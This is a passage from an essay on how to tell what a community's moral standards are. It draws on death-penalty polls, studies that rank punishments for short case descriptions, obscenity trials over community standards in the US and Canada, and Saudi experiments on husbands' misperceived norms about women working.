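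Informed opinion may also depend on who chooses the facts people are taught. Marshall's first fact was that the death penalty deters no better than prison. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the studies published since the 1970s and concluded that they could not show whether capital punishment raises the murder rate, lowers it, or has no effect on it. A fully informed citizen today would have to be told that the effect is unknown. A prosecutor would probably want the citizen to learn about the victims in as much detail as about the costs.

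### What Americans say now

In *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*, Jones (2026) reports that 49 per cent of American adults favour the death penalty for convicted murderers and 45 per cent oppose it. Support was last below 50 per cent in 1971. According to Catholic Standard's *Poll* (2026), Gallup considered the result statistically similar to the previous year's 52 per cent. Support has clearly fallen over the long term, however, from 80 per cent in 1994.

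Gallup conducted the poll from 1 to 19 October. Miller (2026) points out in *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution* that interviews began the day after Tennessee tried to execute Christa Pike, who survived two doses of pentobarbital. Many respondents who heard a general question about convicted murderers may therefore have been thinking of Pike.

Fewer people choose the death penalty when a question offers an alternative. In October 2019 Gallup found that 56 per cent of Americans favoured the death penalty when it asked about that alone. In a second survey later that month, it asked whether the better penalty for murder was death or life imprisonment with "absolutely no possibility of parole". Only 36 per cent chose death, and 60 per cent chose life. If both samples represent the same public, at least 16 per cent of Americans favoured the death penalty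 and thought another punishment better. The two answers are consistent, because someone can want the death penalty to be available for the worst murderers and prefer a different penalty for most. But an inquirer who took "in favour" to mean "this is what murderers should get" would have overstated support for executions by 20 points.

Neither question is about morality. *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Cerda, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey that covered it. In July 2026, 66 per cent of American adults favoured the death penalty for murder and 68 per cent said it was morally justified, while 59 per cent said it did not deter serious crime. At least a quarter of adults must therefore favour the death penalty despite believing that it does not deter, the fact on which Marshall relied most.

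Pew's 66 per cent is 17 points above Gallup's figure for the same year. The failed execution came between the two surveys, but it can't explain most of the difference, since Gallup had found only 52 per cent a year before. The method of interviewing probably matters more. Pew's respondents answer online, whereas Gallup has usually asked this question by telephone, and when Pew tried both methods in 2020 it found support 13 points higher online. Some people apparently endorse executions online but hesitate to do so aloud to a stranger. It is not obvious whether the private or the spoken answer is the better guide to their morality.

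Politicians can also choose how abstractly to describe a community's morality. In November 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, announced that he would commute more than 500 death sentences. In an open letter that Miller quotes, he called state killing "incompatible with California's values", among them justice and human decency. Californians would surely endorse both values, but in 2012 and 2016 narrow majorities voted to keep the death penalty. Newsom also said that he was following his conscience, which explains his decision more convincingly than his appeal to California's values.

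### Many short cases

Polls about capital punishment concern one penalty for one crime. Paul Robinson, a criminal law scholar, and John Darley, a psychologist, wanted to know what the public thought about criminal law as a whole. They believed people obey the law partly because they trust its moral judgment, and that a code which often punishes conduct people excuse, or excuses conduct they condemn, will lose that trust. In *Justice, Liability, and Blame* (1995), they reported eighteen studies that compared the public's judgments with the Model Penal Code.

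They wrote sets of short stories about attempted crime and self-defence and asked respondents what should happen to the person in each story, rather than asking for their general views on these subjects. The stories in a set differed in one legally important respect. In one story a would-be thief has only bought tools, in the next he has reached the building, and in another he has opened the safe. Respondents could say that he should not be liable, or that he was guilty but should receive no punishment, or they could pick a sentence on a scale from one day in prison through two weeks, two months and so on up to life imprisonment and death.

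Verdicts on particular cases show where people draw a line even if they cannot state the rule behind it, which avoids a problem with Dworkin's demand for reasons. The verdicts Robinson and Darley collected also differed clearly from the Model Penal Code. The Code generally punishes an attempt as severely as the completed crime, on the theory that someone who tries to kill and misses is just as dangerous as someone who succeeds. Robinson and Darley's respondents gave considerably less punishment for attempts, apparently because they cared whether anybody was hurt.

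In later work, Robinson and others used rank order to measure how far people agree.

| Case | First respondent | Second respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Taking pies from a buffet | 1 day | 2 months |
| Burglary | 2 months | 3 years |
| Armed robbery | 1 year | 15 years |
| Planned murder | 15 years | Death |

The two respondents in the table disagree about every sentence, but they put the four cases in the same order. The usual measure of such agreement is Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W. If *m* people rank *n* cases, W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)), where *S* is calculated by adding up the ranks each case received and then summing the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 when everybody gives the same order and 0 when every case has the same total. In the table the totals are 2, 4, 6 and 8, so *S* is 20 and W is 1.

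In 2007 Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban asked 64 people to rank 24 short case descriptions by how much punishment each offender deserved. The cases ranged from trivial thefts and cheating to killings with torture. Agreement on the order, measured by Kendall's W (where 1 means identical rankings), was 0.95, and it was 0.88 among 246 people surveyed online. Differences of income, education and politics had little effect on the order, which is hard to explain if blame is a matter of personal taste.

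It is easy to read too much into this figure, though. Most people can see that torturing someone to death is worse than stealing pies, so a set of cases with that wide a range will give a high W even if people disagree about neighbouring ones. W also doesn't measure how severe people think the punishments should be. Robinson and Darley answered that once a society fixes its most severe punishment, the order of the cases determines most of the rest, because many degrees of blame have to fit into a limited range. But a legislature would still have to decide whether the most severe punishment should be fifteen years or death, the question that divided the justices in *Furman*.

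Short cases can also be used to measure how long people think prison sentences should be. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (1997) describes a factorial survey, in which researchers vary the features of each crime independently and give the resulting descriptions to many people. They can then estimate how much each feature adds to the sentence. For example, if the public thought about fraud as deterrence theorists do, the prison terms they chose should rise in proportion to the money stolen. Wellington had only his own judgments about a few cases. Peter Rossi and Richard Berk, the sociologists who carried out the Commission's study, found that typical public sentences were fairly close to the federal guidelines, with some large exceptions. One was that the guidelines then punished dealers in crack cocaine far more heavily than dealers in other hard drugs, which respondents saw no reason to do.

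### Agreement on the core

Robinson and Kurzban's 24 cases all involved physical aggression, taking property, or deception in a transaction, which they called the core of wrongdoing. Agreement dropped sharply on a dozen other cases they tested outside that core, including drug and sex offences.

Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman argued in 2010 that even the agreement on the core was partly a product of how the researchers wrote the cases. Readers of a short description learn who attacked whom and why, but in a real trial people have to decide that for themselves, and their values affect what they see. The three had previously shown 1,350 Americans a police video of a car chase that ended when an officer rammed the fleeing driver, who was left paralysed. The Supreme Court had thought that no reasonable juror could watch it and find the force unjustified. Most viewers agreed with the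 officer, but substantial numbers did not, and black, poorer and more liberal viewers were more likely to side with the driver. They were disagreeing about the use of force against a person, which is central to criminal law.

Robinson, Kurzban and the law professor Owen Jones replied that they had never claimed agreement about everything and had themselves reported the disagreement outside the core. They also said that people who disagree about what someone did can still agree on what a given act deserves. Viewers who think the fleeing driver was about to kill a pedestrian and viewers who think the road was empty might agree on when the police may ram a car.

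This reply successfully defends the original claim, and it usefully distinguishes disagreement about facts from disagreement about standards. It is less reassuring for a judge, because court cases are usually about questions such as whether a frightened householder fired too soon or whether a woman consented, rather than whether torture is worse than theft. In such cases, it is often unclear whether jurors who disagree have different standards or only different views of what happened. A researcher can use the short-case method to help find out, by holding the facts fixed and seeing whether the disagreement goes away.

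### The slogan, the sentence or the informed judgment

There is least reason to treat the three-strikes slogan as Hamilton County's standard, because its supporters abandoned it in most cases when they judged a particular offender it applied to. Their support is still evidence that they thought repeat offenders deserve more punishment than first offenders, but it doesn't show that they thought a third burglary deserves life imprisonment.

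Informed judgment is sometimes better evidence of a community's morality than Marshall's critics might allow. *Crime, Punishment and Public Opinion* cites a 1997 survey in which Florida residents thought prisoners served 40 per cent of their sentences, when the state expected them to serve 85 per cent. Suppose a resident wants a robber to spend eight years in prison. Because he thinks the robber will serve 40 per cent of the sentence, he will ask for twenty years, and the robber will serve seventeen. Telling him the true figure changes his answer to the pollster without changing his view of what robbers deserve, so an inquirer should prefer the corrected answer. But Marshall hoped that information would change what people thought murderers deserved, and a judge who relies on that hope is describing a morality the community doesn't yet have.

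The sentence people choose for a described offender is the closest of the three to what Hart meant by critical behaviour. But verdicts can reflect standards that nobody would defend. After *Gregg*, the legal scholar David Baldus and his colleagues studied more than 2,000 murder cases in Georgia. Controlling for dozens of other factors, they found that defendants charged with killing a white person were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing a black person. Taken literally, these decisions express a rule that white lives matter more. Both prosecutors and jurors helped produce the pattern, and few of them would have stated such a rule aloud.

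Liars' excuses show that they accept the rule they broke. An inquirer could look for similar signs here by showing people their general opinion beside their verdicts and asking which they would change. If Georgia's jurors were embarrassed by the pattern in their sentences, equality was their standard and the sentences breached it, but if they defended the pattern, the sentences were their standard. Nearly all the residents of Hamilton County wanted exceptions to the law, which partly answers the question for them. Prothro and Grigg's interviewers could have asked the same question of a Tallahassee voter who believed in equal citizenship but would have barred a black candidate, though it is far from certain which view he would have given up in 1960.

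## Obscenity: which community, and what people do in private

Polls and verdicts record what people tell an interviewer or decide in a jury room. Whether a film is legal in the United States depends partly on the community's standards, so lawyers in obscenity trials have also offered evidence of what people watch when they expect nobody to find out.

The test comes from the prosecution of Marvin Miller, who mailed explicit brochures to a restaurant in Newport Beach, California. The manager and his mother opened them and complained to the police. The trial judge told the jurors to apply the standards of California, and they convicted him. In *Miller v. California* (1973), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices approved that instruction and held that a work is obscene only if it meets three conditions. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, must find that the work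 as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex. The work must depict sexual conduct in a way that is patently offensive by the same standards. It must also lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. This last condition does not depend on the community. In a 1987 case, which *The Myth Revisited* (Kinsley, 2026) identifies as the Court's most recent on obscenity, the Court asked whether a reasonable person would find such value in the work, so a good novel is protected even in a town that dislikes it.

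Chief Justice Warren Burger allowed a state standard mostly for practical reasons. He thought the country was too big and diverse for anyone to formulate one standard for all fifty states. He also saw no reason why people in Maine or Mississippi should accept public displays that people in Las Vegas or New York tolerate. Jurors were to consider the average person so that they would not judge a work by its effect on somebody unusually sensitive.

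Learned Hand had tried to answer this sort of question for the whole country in *Repouille*. A smaller community makes the question easier only if jurors know what their neighbours think, and the prosecutors in Miller's case did not rely on jurors knowing this. They called a police officer who had surveyed the state and had testified as an expert 26 times in the previous year. On the same day as *Miller*, the Court ruled in another case that prosecutors need no expert once the jurors have the films themselves, although jurors cannot learn from watching a film what anybody else in the county would think of it.

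### A town, a state, a nation or a website

*Miller* permits a state standard but does not require one. The Utah Legislature's *Pornographic and Harmful Materials and Performances* (2025), for example, refers to current standards in the "vicinage" of the offence, meaning the surrounding area.

The choice of community can decide a case. Suppose a film offends 80 per cent of a state's one million rural residents and 30 per cent of its three million city residents. Most rural residents find it offensive, but only 42.5 per cent of the state's residents do. If the rest of the country is like the cities, the national figure is lower still, and among subscribers to the website that carries the film it may be close to zero.

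A Tennessee jury convicted Robert and Carleen Thomas, who ran an online bulletin board from California, after a government agent in Tennessee gained access to it. The Thomases would have preferred to be judged by the standards of internet users, a community that Index on Censorship describes as larger and decidedly more liberal. The appeals court was unsympathetic, partly because the Thomases screened their members and could have turned away applicants from Tennessee. The defence lawyer Lawrence Walters, in *Lessons Learned from the Recent Round of Obscenity Prosecutions*, records the later criticism that an ordinary website had no such control. This criticism is weaker now that sites can block visitors by location, as Pornhub did to people in Utah in 2023.

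Local standards also let prosecutors choose the community. When federal agents wanted to prosecute Paul Little, a Californian producer of extreme films, postal inspectors in Tampa ordered his videos. FindLaw's *Should the obscenity standard for Internet speech be national or local* objects that prosecutors could have done the same anywhere that gets mail. A seller who serves the whole country then has to satisfy its strictest district. In 2009 the federal appeals court for the western states adopted a national standard for the internet, but the court that covers Florida refused to follow it in Little's case a few months later. As Kinsley notes, the Supreme Court has never resolved the disagreement. A national standard would stop prosecutors from choosing the community, but jurors would again have to decide what the standards of the whole country are, which Burger thought nobody could do.

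Prosecution counts are a poor way to find the strict communities, because the numbers are tiny and probably reflect prosecutors' priorities more than local opinion. In Kinsley's catalogue of state cases since 2015, Pennsylvania and Indiana have four each, while Alabama, Tennessee and Burger's own example, Mississippi, have none.

The journalist William Saletan, interviewed for WNYC's *The Google Defense*, argued that the relevant community for online pornography is its online audience, which is more spread out than any town and has much narrower tastes. If so, almost nothing would be obscene, because people who object to a film rarely subscribe to the site that shows it. Defining the community this way has the same flaw as defining a society by its shared morality. But the users of a website can have moral standards of their own. They might all enjoy explicit pictures and still ban a member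 who posted explicit pictures of his former girlfriend without her consent. Kinsley found that American state prosecutors increasingly use obscenity law against that conduct.

### What Canadians would let others watch

Canadian judges applied a single national standard. In *Towne Cinema* (1985), a case about a sex film called *Dracula Sucks* that an Edmonton cinema had shown, Chief Justice Brian Dickson held that the standard was one of tolerance rather than taste. As Moon explains in the *Ottawa Law Review*, judges had to consider what Canadians would tolerate other Canadians seeing, not what they would tolerate seeing themselves.

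Dickson wanted judges to find the community's standard objectively instead of projecting their own ideas, and his question removes one source of error. Many people who can't bear horror films don't object to their neighbours watching them, so their dislike is a matter of taste and not evidence of a moral rule.

But people also tolerate things they consider wrong. Imagine a town of 100 adults in which 70 would not watch a certain film, 40 would think worse of a neighbour who did, and 15 would want the cinema to stop showing it. Dickson's test would count the 15, not the 70. Someone studying the town's morality needs to count the 40, because they blame others for watching the film. A Canadian ruling that the public would tolerate a film therefore did not mean that the public approved of it, or even that most people thought it innocent. Devlin had said much the same about English attitudes to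 adultery.

Dickson did not require evidence of what Canadians would tolerate. Moon notes that judges could draw on their own knowledge of public attitudes, a practice Jerome Frank had criticized in *Repouille*. Xtra, a Canadian LGBTQ magazine, reports a common criticism that the standard was "an exercise in fiction". The standard was supposed to be the same in small-town New Brunswick and downtown Toronto, and it let courts apply their own morality.

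The Supreme Court of Canada came to a similar view in *Labaye* (2005). Jean-Paul Labaye ran a club in Montreal where members and their guests had or watched group sex behind a locked door. A court convicted him of keeping a place for indecent acts, but the Supreme Court acquitted him, seven to two. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin thought it very hard to say objectively what a diverse society would tolerate, and feared that judges and jurors would answer with their own opinions.

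Under the new test, prosecutors must prove that the conduct causes harm or a significant risk of it, and that the harm is serious enough to be incompatible with the proper functioning of society. McLachlin gave three examples of such harm: confronting people with something they have not chosen to see, making others more likely to behave antisocially, and injuring the participants. She found none of them in a club where everyone present, including the spectators, had come willingly.

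The harm must also threaten a value that Canadians have recognised in their Constitution or a similar fundamental law. That makes the test closer to Dworkin's search for the principles behind a community's institutions than to a poll. The dissenting judges objected that the test made the community's own values irrelevant. Markovic, in *The Right to Swing?*, agrees with the acquittal but is puzzled by the move to a test based on harm alone, and quotes the *Globe and Mail*'s view that the decision made "no sense".

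The new test may not have solved the problem that worried McLachlin. Jochelson and Gacek, in *Reconstitutions of Harm*, reviewed later cases and concluded that judges still fill gaps in the evidence with their own tastes. When judges may infer harm without proof, they have nearly as much freedom as when they may guess what Canadians tolerate.

### The video shops of Utah County

American lawyers have sometimes tried to replace such guesses with evidence of what people do. In October 1996 sheriff's officers in Utah County, a very conservative area, seized nearly 1,000 videos from two shops in the Movie Buffs chain. Prosecutors charged the general manager, Larry Peterman, with fifteen counts of distributing pornography. The first jury could not agree. According to Deseret News' *Jury finds owner of video store not guilty*, one juror found the films pornographic but was uneasy about setting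 a standard for the community.

Both sides used local businesses as evidence of the standard. At the first trial, a detective testified that he had visited 31 video shops and found nothing comparable for rent (Deseret News, *Movie Buffs trial gets stranger*). At the second, in March 1999, prosecutors called four shop owners to explain what they refused to stock. One said she would not carry anything she would be embarrassed to watch beside her fourteen-year-old daughter (Deseret News, *Skin flicks draw scant interest*). Her rule is sensible for a family shop but a poor guide to what the county would let adults rent.

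Peterman's lawyer, Randy Spencer, had his investigators buy magazines and videos from chain stores in the county and record the sex films that local hotels offered their guests. Prosecutors asked the judge not to let the jury see evidence of what other businesses sold. They argued, in a motion quoted by The Salt Lake Tribune (1999), that Peterman's films were no less of an affront to the community "because others share in his vulgar activities". This is Hart's distinction between a habit and a rule, and logically they were right. Judge Steven Hansen inspected Spencer's collection at a pretrial hearing and refused to dismiss the charges, so the case went to the jury.

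The jurors told local reporters that they had deliberated for about two and a half hours and acquitted Peterman because the town of Lehi had licensed his shop after its police chief inspected another branch. The county attorney complained that they had failed to set a standard. Now I Know's *You Know It If They See It*, which quotes the *New York Times*, gives a popular version in which Spencer obtained cable and satellite records showing that residents bought a disproportionate number of sex films, and the jurors acquitted Peterman after a few minutes.

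The evidence of conduct did have some influence. Kimberlee Clem, one of the jurors, wrote afterwards in *Porn sells in Utah County* that four of the six would have acquitted Peterman on community standards if they had needed to decide that question. Clem noted that residents had rented well over 150 adult films a month from each shop. That shows a steady market, but a few dozen customers can sustain one whatever everyone else thinks. Thirty-five people renting one film a week would account for 150 a month, and each town had thousands of adults.

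### Internet searches in Pensacola

Search data seemed to offer a view of many more people. In 2008 Florida prosecutors were preparing to try Clinton McCowen, who ran a pornographic website from near Pensacola. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer to Use Google Search Stats to Defend Obscenity Case*, his lawyer, Walters, planned to show that people there were more likely to search Google for "orgy" than for "apple pie" or "watermelon". MediaPost's *Searching for a Defense* reports that the judge had defined the community as a four-county area around Pensacola.

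No jury heard the comparison, because the parties settled. McCowen pleaded guilty to money laundering and received 48 months in prison. Walters points out that nobody ever judged McCowen's films obscene. In another trial a month earlier, Walters had run searches in the courtroom to show jurors that sexual websites vastly outnumbered those about a famous college quarterback, but they still convicted his client.

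The jurors had good reason not to be persuaded. A count of websites measures what people around the world have published, not what people in Florida accept. The Pensacola figures were local, but the comparison with apple pie was misleading because, as Salon (2008) pointed out, people curious about orgies go to Google, whereas people who want pie go to a diner. Google's figures also give a term's share of all searches, not the number of people who typed it, so a few people who search often can count for more than many who search occasionally. And someone who searches for "orgy" may not want to see the sort of film that McCowen made.

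### What hypocrisy is evidence of

Walters believed that jurors often "condemn material that they routinely consume in private", as CBS News' *The Biggest Little Industry On The Web* quotes him. Community-wide totals for buying and disapproval cannot show this. In a *New York Times* article from 2000, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Pervasive, Popular, Profitable, and Private* reproduces in part, distributors estimated that 20 per cent of households with a video recorder or cable would pay to watch an explicit film. If the other 80 per cent condemned such films, and only they did, both buying and condemnation would be common without anyone condemning what they watched. An inquirer therefore has to ask the same people what they watch and what they condemn.

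Suppose the inquirer finds people who publicly condemn obscene material but watch it at home. These people may be repeating a standard they no longer believe. They may believe it but be too weak-willed to keep it. Saletan reports that the Florida prosecutors saw Pensacola this way, and he agreed with them on this point, since "we all aspire to be better than we are". Or these people may object only to public display, so watching at home doesn't break their own rule. American law draws a similar line. Calvert (2010) notes that people have a constitutional right to keep obscene material at home, but not to receive it.

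Critical behaviour can help to tell these explanations apart, as the table shows.

| Behaviour | The standard is dead | People are weak-willed | They condemn only public display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Stops once they learn that others don't mind | Continues even among people who don't mind | Mainly from children and passers-by |
| Shame | About being seen, if at all | Also when nobody could find out | Only if others were made to see it |
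| When caught | "Everybody does it" | "I shouldn't have" | "I was in my own home" |
| Blame | For show, or not at all | For themselves as well as others | For the window display, not the customer |

Concealment is the easiest of these to observe and probably the least informative. When officers raided Movie Buffs, they took lists of customers, and ACLU of Utah's *Roe v. Utah County (1999)* describes how three people who believed they were on the lists went to court to protect their privacy. They may have been ashamed, afraid of their neighbours, or convinced that the matter was private, as most people think their medical records are. The *Times* reported that sales soared once customers no longer had to risk embarrassment in a shop. This shows that people expected disapproval, but they may have been wrong, since neighbours can all hide the same habit from one another. Clem wondered whether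 the standards that residents "believe we have" were real.

Guilt that people feel when nobody could find out is much better evidence of a standard they still hold, though an inquirer has to rely on what they say about it. Excuses are easier to check. One of the Utah shop owners testified that he avoided films his customers might find offensive. When Spencer showed him sexual scenes from films the shop stocked, he said, "I'd probably pull them". He did not defend the films or say that times had changed, which suggests that he accepted the standard and had been careless about it. But he was speaking as a witness in a prosecution for similar sales.

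The Provo Marriott is another ambiguous case. Deseret News' *Marriott manager takes the Fifth at Movie Buffs hearing* reports that the hotel stopped offering sex films after its manager received a subpoena, and that its lawyer said the chain did not want to offend the community. A business that believed the community no longer held the standard might have defended its films. But fear of prosecution would explain the withdrawal equally well, since the manager also refused to answer questions that might incriminate him.

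Selective blame is the most useful sign because the explanations predict different targets. The case against Peterman began when a five-year-old wandered into the adult section of one of his shops and picked up a video. Spencer argued that prosecutors had singled out Movie Buffs largely because its films came in oversized boxes that people noticed. Both points suggest that residents objected to display. But Movie Buffs kept its adult films in a separate room, and Oldham reports in a student newspaper that a defence investigator found a shop in Orem selling adult material right beside the children's section. If display were all that mattered, the Orem shop should have been in more trouble. One prosecutor replied that only Peterman had been distributing this kind of material in 1996, so the films themselves may have mattered too.

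The table omits a kind of hypocrisy that blame can also reveal. Some people would condemn a neighbour for renting a film but feel wronged if the neighbour condemned them for the same thing. They use the rule against others without accepting it as a standard for themselves. If most of a community did this, its members would criticise each other a great deal, but the rule would have very little of what Hart called the internal aspect.

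Open conduct is better evidence than private conduct that a community has abandoned a standard, because nobody can explain it as a lapse that people tried to hide. In the 2000s, the law professor Amy Adler used this kind of evidence to argue that standards of display had changed enormously. Pornography had once been widespread but hidden, Adler wrote, and now its stars appeared on television and large companies such as Marriott and AT&T distributed it. The television example is persuasive, but the corporate one is less so, because the *Times* found that the big cable and satellite firms hardly advertised their sex films and mentioned them in annual reports only in the vaguest euphemisms, as if investors would rather not hear about them.

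### Proposals to drop community standards

Some American politicians now want obscenity law to stop relying on community standards. Kinsley reports that Project 2025, a plan for government from the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls for outlawing pornography altogether. In May 2025 Senator Mike Lee of Utah and Representative Mary Miller of Illinois introduced a narrower measure, the Interstate Obscenity Definition Act. It would remove community standards from the federal definition of obscenity, which would then cover sexual depictions that are objectively intended to arouse, appeal to a prurient interest and lack serious value. Lee called the existing definition hazy and unenforceable.

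The bill went to committee in both houses. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Like McLachlin, the sponsors would replace a standard that nobody can find with one written down in law. But her test protects harmless conduct even if most Canadians dislike it, whereas their bill could make a film obscene in a town where nobody minds it. The bill would probably not survive a challenge in its present form, because *Miller* interprets the First Amendment, which Congress cannot change by statute. Prosecutors would still have to prove that a film was patently offensive by some community's standards unless the Supreme Court abandoned that requirement.

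## Women's work in Saudi Arabia: private opinion and perceived norms

In an anonymous survey, 82 per cent of young married men in Saudi Arabia said that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Yet in early 2018 only 4 per cent of these men had a wife who did. Because husbands usually had the final word on the matter, someone who looked only at how households behaved would probably conclude that the men disapproved. In Utah County, by contrast, some residents seem to have privately done things they publicly condemned.

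One possible explanation is what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a standard but wrongly think that most others accept it. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students to rate, on a scale from 1 to 11, how comfortable they were with alcohol and how comfortable the average student was. Students rated themselves at 5.3 on average and the average student at just above 7, according to Nautilus' *This Psychological Concept Could Be Shaping the Presidential Election*. If they answered honestly, they overestimated, on average, how comfortable other students were with alcohol.

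A member's private belief is what he thinks is right, and the perceived norm is what he thinks other members approve or disapprove of. Public behaviour is better evidence of the perceived norm than of private belief, because people adjust what they do in public to the reactions they expect. But it is still poor evidence of the norm, because Saudi wives might also have stayed at home because they could not find jobs or childcare, or because they preferred to.

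### Five hundred husbands in Riyadh

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports an experiment on whether perceived norms made a difference. In October 2017, the researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35, all with at least some college education, to a hotel in Riyadh. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same area, and the average man knew 15 of the other 29. Each man used his phone to agree or disagree that women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others in his session agreed. The man with the closest guess won a $20 gift card, which gave everyone a reason to guess carefully.

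Eighty-seven per cent of the men agreed with the statement. On average, they guessed that 63 per cent did, and 72 per cent of them guessed too low.

Bursztyn and colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance, but the term doesn't quite fit, because the median guess was 67 per cent. Most of these men knew that they were in the majority and were wrong only about its size. The term fits better in a 2020 national survey, in which 84 per cent of men supported women's work. Among the 59 per cent who rarely or very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, the average guess was below 45 per cent, compared with 80 per cent among men who discussed it very often. Men may have misjudged each other's views because they didn't discuss them, or they may have kept quiet because they expected disapproval.

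After the men had guessed, the researchers showed a random half of those in Riyadh the true level of agreement in their session. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched Saudi women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men and got usable answers from 381.

| Outcome | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
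| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |

The difference in employment could easily be due to chance, but the other differences probably are not. Among men who had guessed too low, the correction raised sign-ups from 21 to 34 per cent. It made no clear difference to men who had guessed too high, as one would expect if it worked by changing what men believed about their neighbours. This comparison is only suggestive because the two effects did not differ significantly.

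The later results also rely on what husbands said over the phone. A man who had learned that his neighbours approved of working wives might have been more willing to say that his own wife had applied for a job. Another experiment avoids this problem. A Saudi survey company offered 291 women a day's work, either telephoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. It told half of the women that 82 per cent of young married men supported women working outside the home. Among these women, 33 per cent chose the malls, compared with 18 per cent of the rest. The company's records show that 27 per cent of the informed women turned up to work at the malls, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

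### Answers given to please

The Saudi government was encouraging women to take jobs, so some men may have given the answer they thought the researchers or the authorities wanted. If so, private support was lower than 87 per cent and the men's guesses about each other were more accurate than they seemed. To guard against this, Bursztyn and colleagues did not record names with the answers, turned every other chair round so that nobody could see a neighbour's screen, mixed in questions about unemployment insurance and the minimum wage, and kept Western researchers out of the room.

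They also ran a list experiment in their national survey of about 1,500 men. One group saw three statements about the labour market, and the other saw the same three plus the statement about women. Each man reported only how many statements he agreed with. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of men who agreed with the statement about women, without showing which men they were. The estimate was 80 per cent, close to the 82 per cent who agreed when asked directly.

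Respondents may also have guessed low because they expected other men to lie in the survey. To test this, the researchers asked some respondents how other men would answer and some what other men really believed, and the guesses were nearly identical. To check whether men were agreeing with whatever they read, the 2020 survey had half of them choose between the statement and its opposite, and support was still 82 per cent.

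These checks make it hard to dismiss the men's support as politeness. But they can't measure how much the men cared about it, and the men gave up nothing by agreeing with a statement on a phone.

### Bicchieri's questions

Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who studies social norms, distinguishes beliefs that a single survey question tends to conflate. *A Family of Norms* (Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang, 2023) quotes a definition from her work with colleagues: social norms are "behavioral rules supported by a combination of empirical and normative expectations". Empirical expectations are beliefs about what other people do, and normative expectations are beliefs about what other people think one should do. These other people are the ones whose conduct and opinions the person cares about, which Bicchieri calls the reference network.

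An inquirer who follows this scheme also asks for people's own moral opinions, or personal normative beliefs, and whether they would act differently if their expectations changed. The inquirer might ask, "Suppose most of your neighbours' wives had jobs outside the home, but most of your neighbours disapproved. Would you want your wife to take one?" The inquirer then varies what the neighbours do and what they approve of separately. If the answers change, whether the person follows the rule depends on other people, and the rule is a social norm for that person. Bicchieri classes it as a moral rule instead if the person would follow it whatever others did or thought.

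| What to measure | What the Riyadh experiment found |
|---|---|
| Personal normative belief | 87% said women should be allowed to work outside the home |
| Expectation about conduct | Not measured; about 8% of the men's wives worked outside the home |
| Expectation about approval | The average man guessed that 63% of the others agreed |
| Whether conduct depends on these expectations | Sign-ups rose by 8.5 points when men learned how many approved |

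The last row is better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question, because the men gave up a gift card and supplied their wives' contact details. It shows that some men's choices depended on other men's approval. But about two thirds of the informed men still took the gift card. Their wives may not have wanted a job, or may have been content working from home, as most employed wives did. Some husbands may also have been waiting to see other men's wives go out to work. The researchers could have tested this by telling some of the men how many wives in the neighbourhood already worked outside the home, but the number was so low that hearing it might have discouraged them.

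In another Saudi experiment, reported in *Information and Social Norms*, Aloud and colleagues (2020) surveyed women at a large public university and found that the women underestimated how much their female peers expected to work. Students who learned of their peers' plans raised their own expectations of working.

### What the men had agreed to

The statement in the Riyadh experiment is about what women should be allowed to do. Someone can agree with it and still think that a good mother stays at home, much as Ann Arbor's voters endorsed principles but rejected applications of them.

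Alkhuzam and colleagues found this pattern when they surveyed 477 men and women at King Saud University in 2020. The students strongly supported women's freedom to work outside the home and underestimated how many others did, as in the earlier study. But 86 per cent of the men and 77 per cent of the women agreed that family life suffers when the mother has a full-time job. Most also thought a preschool child is likely to suffer if the mother works. The students did not overestimate how common these opinions were.

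Half of the students then saw the true level of support for women's work, but this did not change how likely they thought they were to have a job at 25 or 30. The uninformed students already put their chance of working at 25 at 83 per cent, which left little room for an increase. The correction unintentionally raised students' estimates of how many male students thought a preschool child would suffer, from 71 per cent among the uninformed to 79 per cent among the informed. The change came from the men, who may have been looking for another reason to think society opposed working women, or hoping for less competition for jobs. The true figure in the first survey was 76 per cent, so the informed students were not obviously more mistaken than the others.

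Few of the students were married, and the researchers measured plans rather than choices, so this is not a straightforward failure to replicate the Riyadh result. It casts more doubt on the claim that Saudi men privately rejected the standard that kept women at home. If that standard was that mothers of young children should not have jobs, the students mostly accepted its rationale and correctly believed that others did too.

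### Sixty countries

Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues asked similar questions of 66,214 people in 60 countries, not including Saudi Arabia, for *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (2023, revised January 2026). On average across countries, 91 per cent of people said that women should be free to work outside the home, and a majority of men said so in every country. People in every country underestimated this support. On average, their estimates were 21 points too low overall, 29 points too low for men and 13 points too low for women.

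Interviewers did most of these surveys by telephone, so the researchers checked again whether people were answering to please the interviewer. People gave almost the same answers to male and female interviewers. Their guesses were also nearly the same whether they were asked how many others "will say that they agree" or how many "will truly agree".

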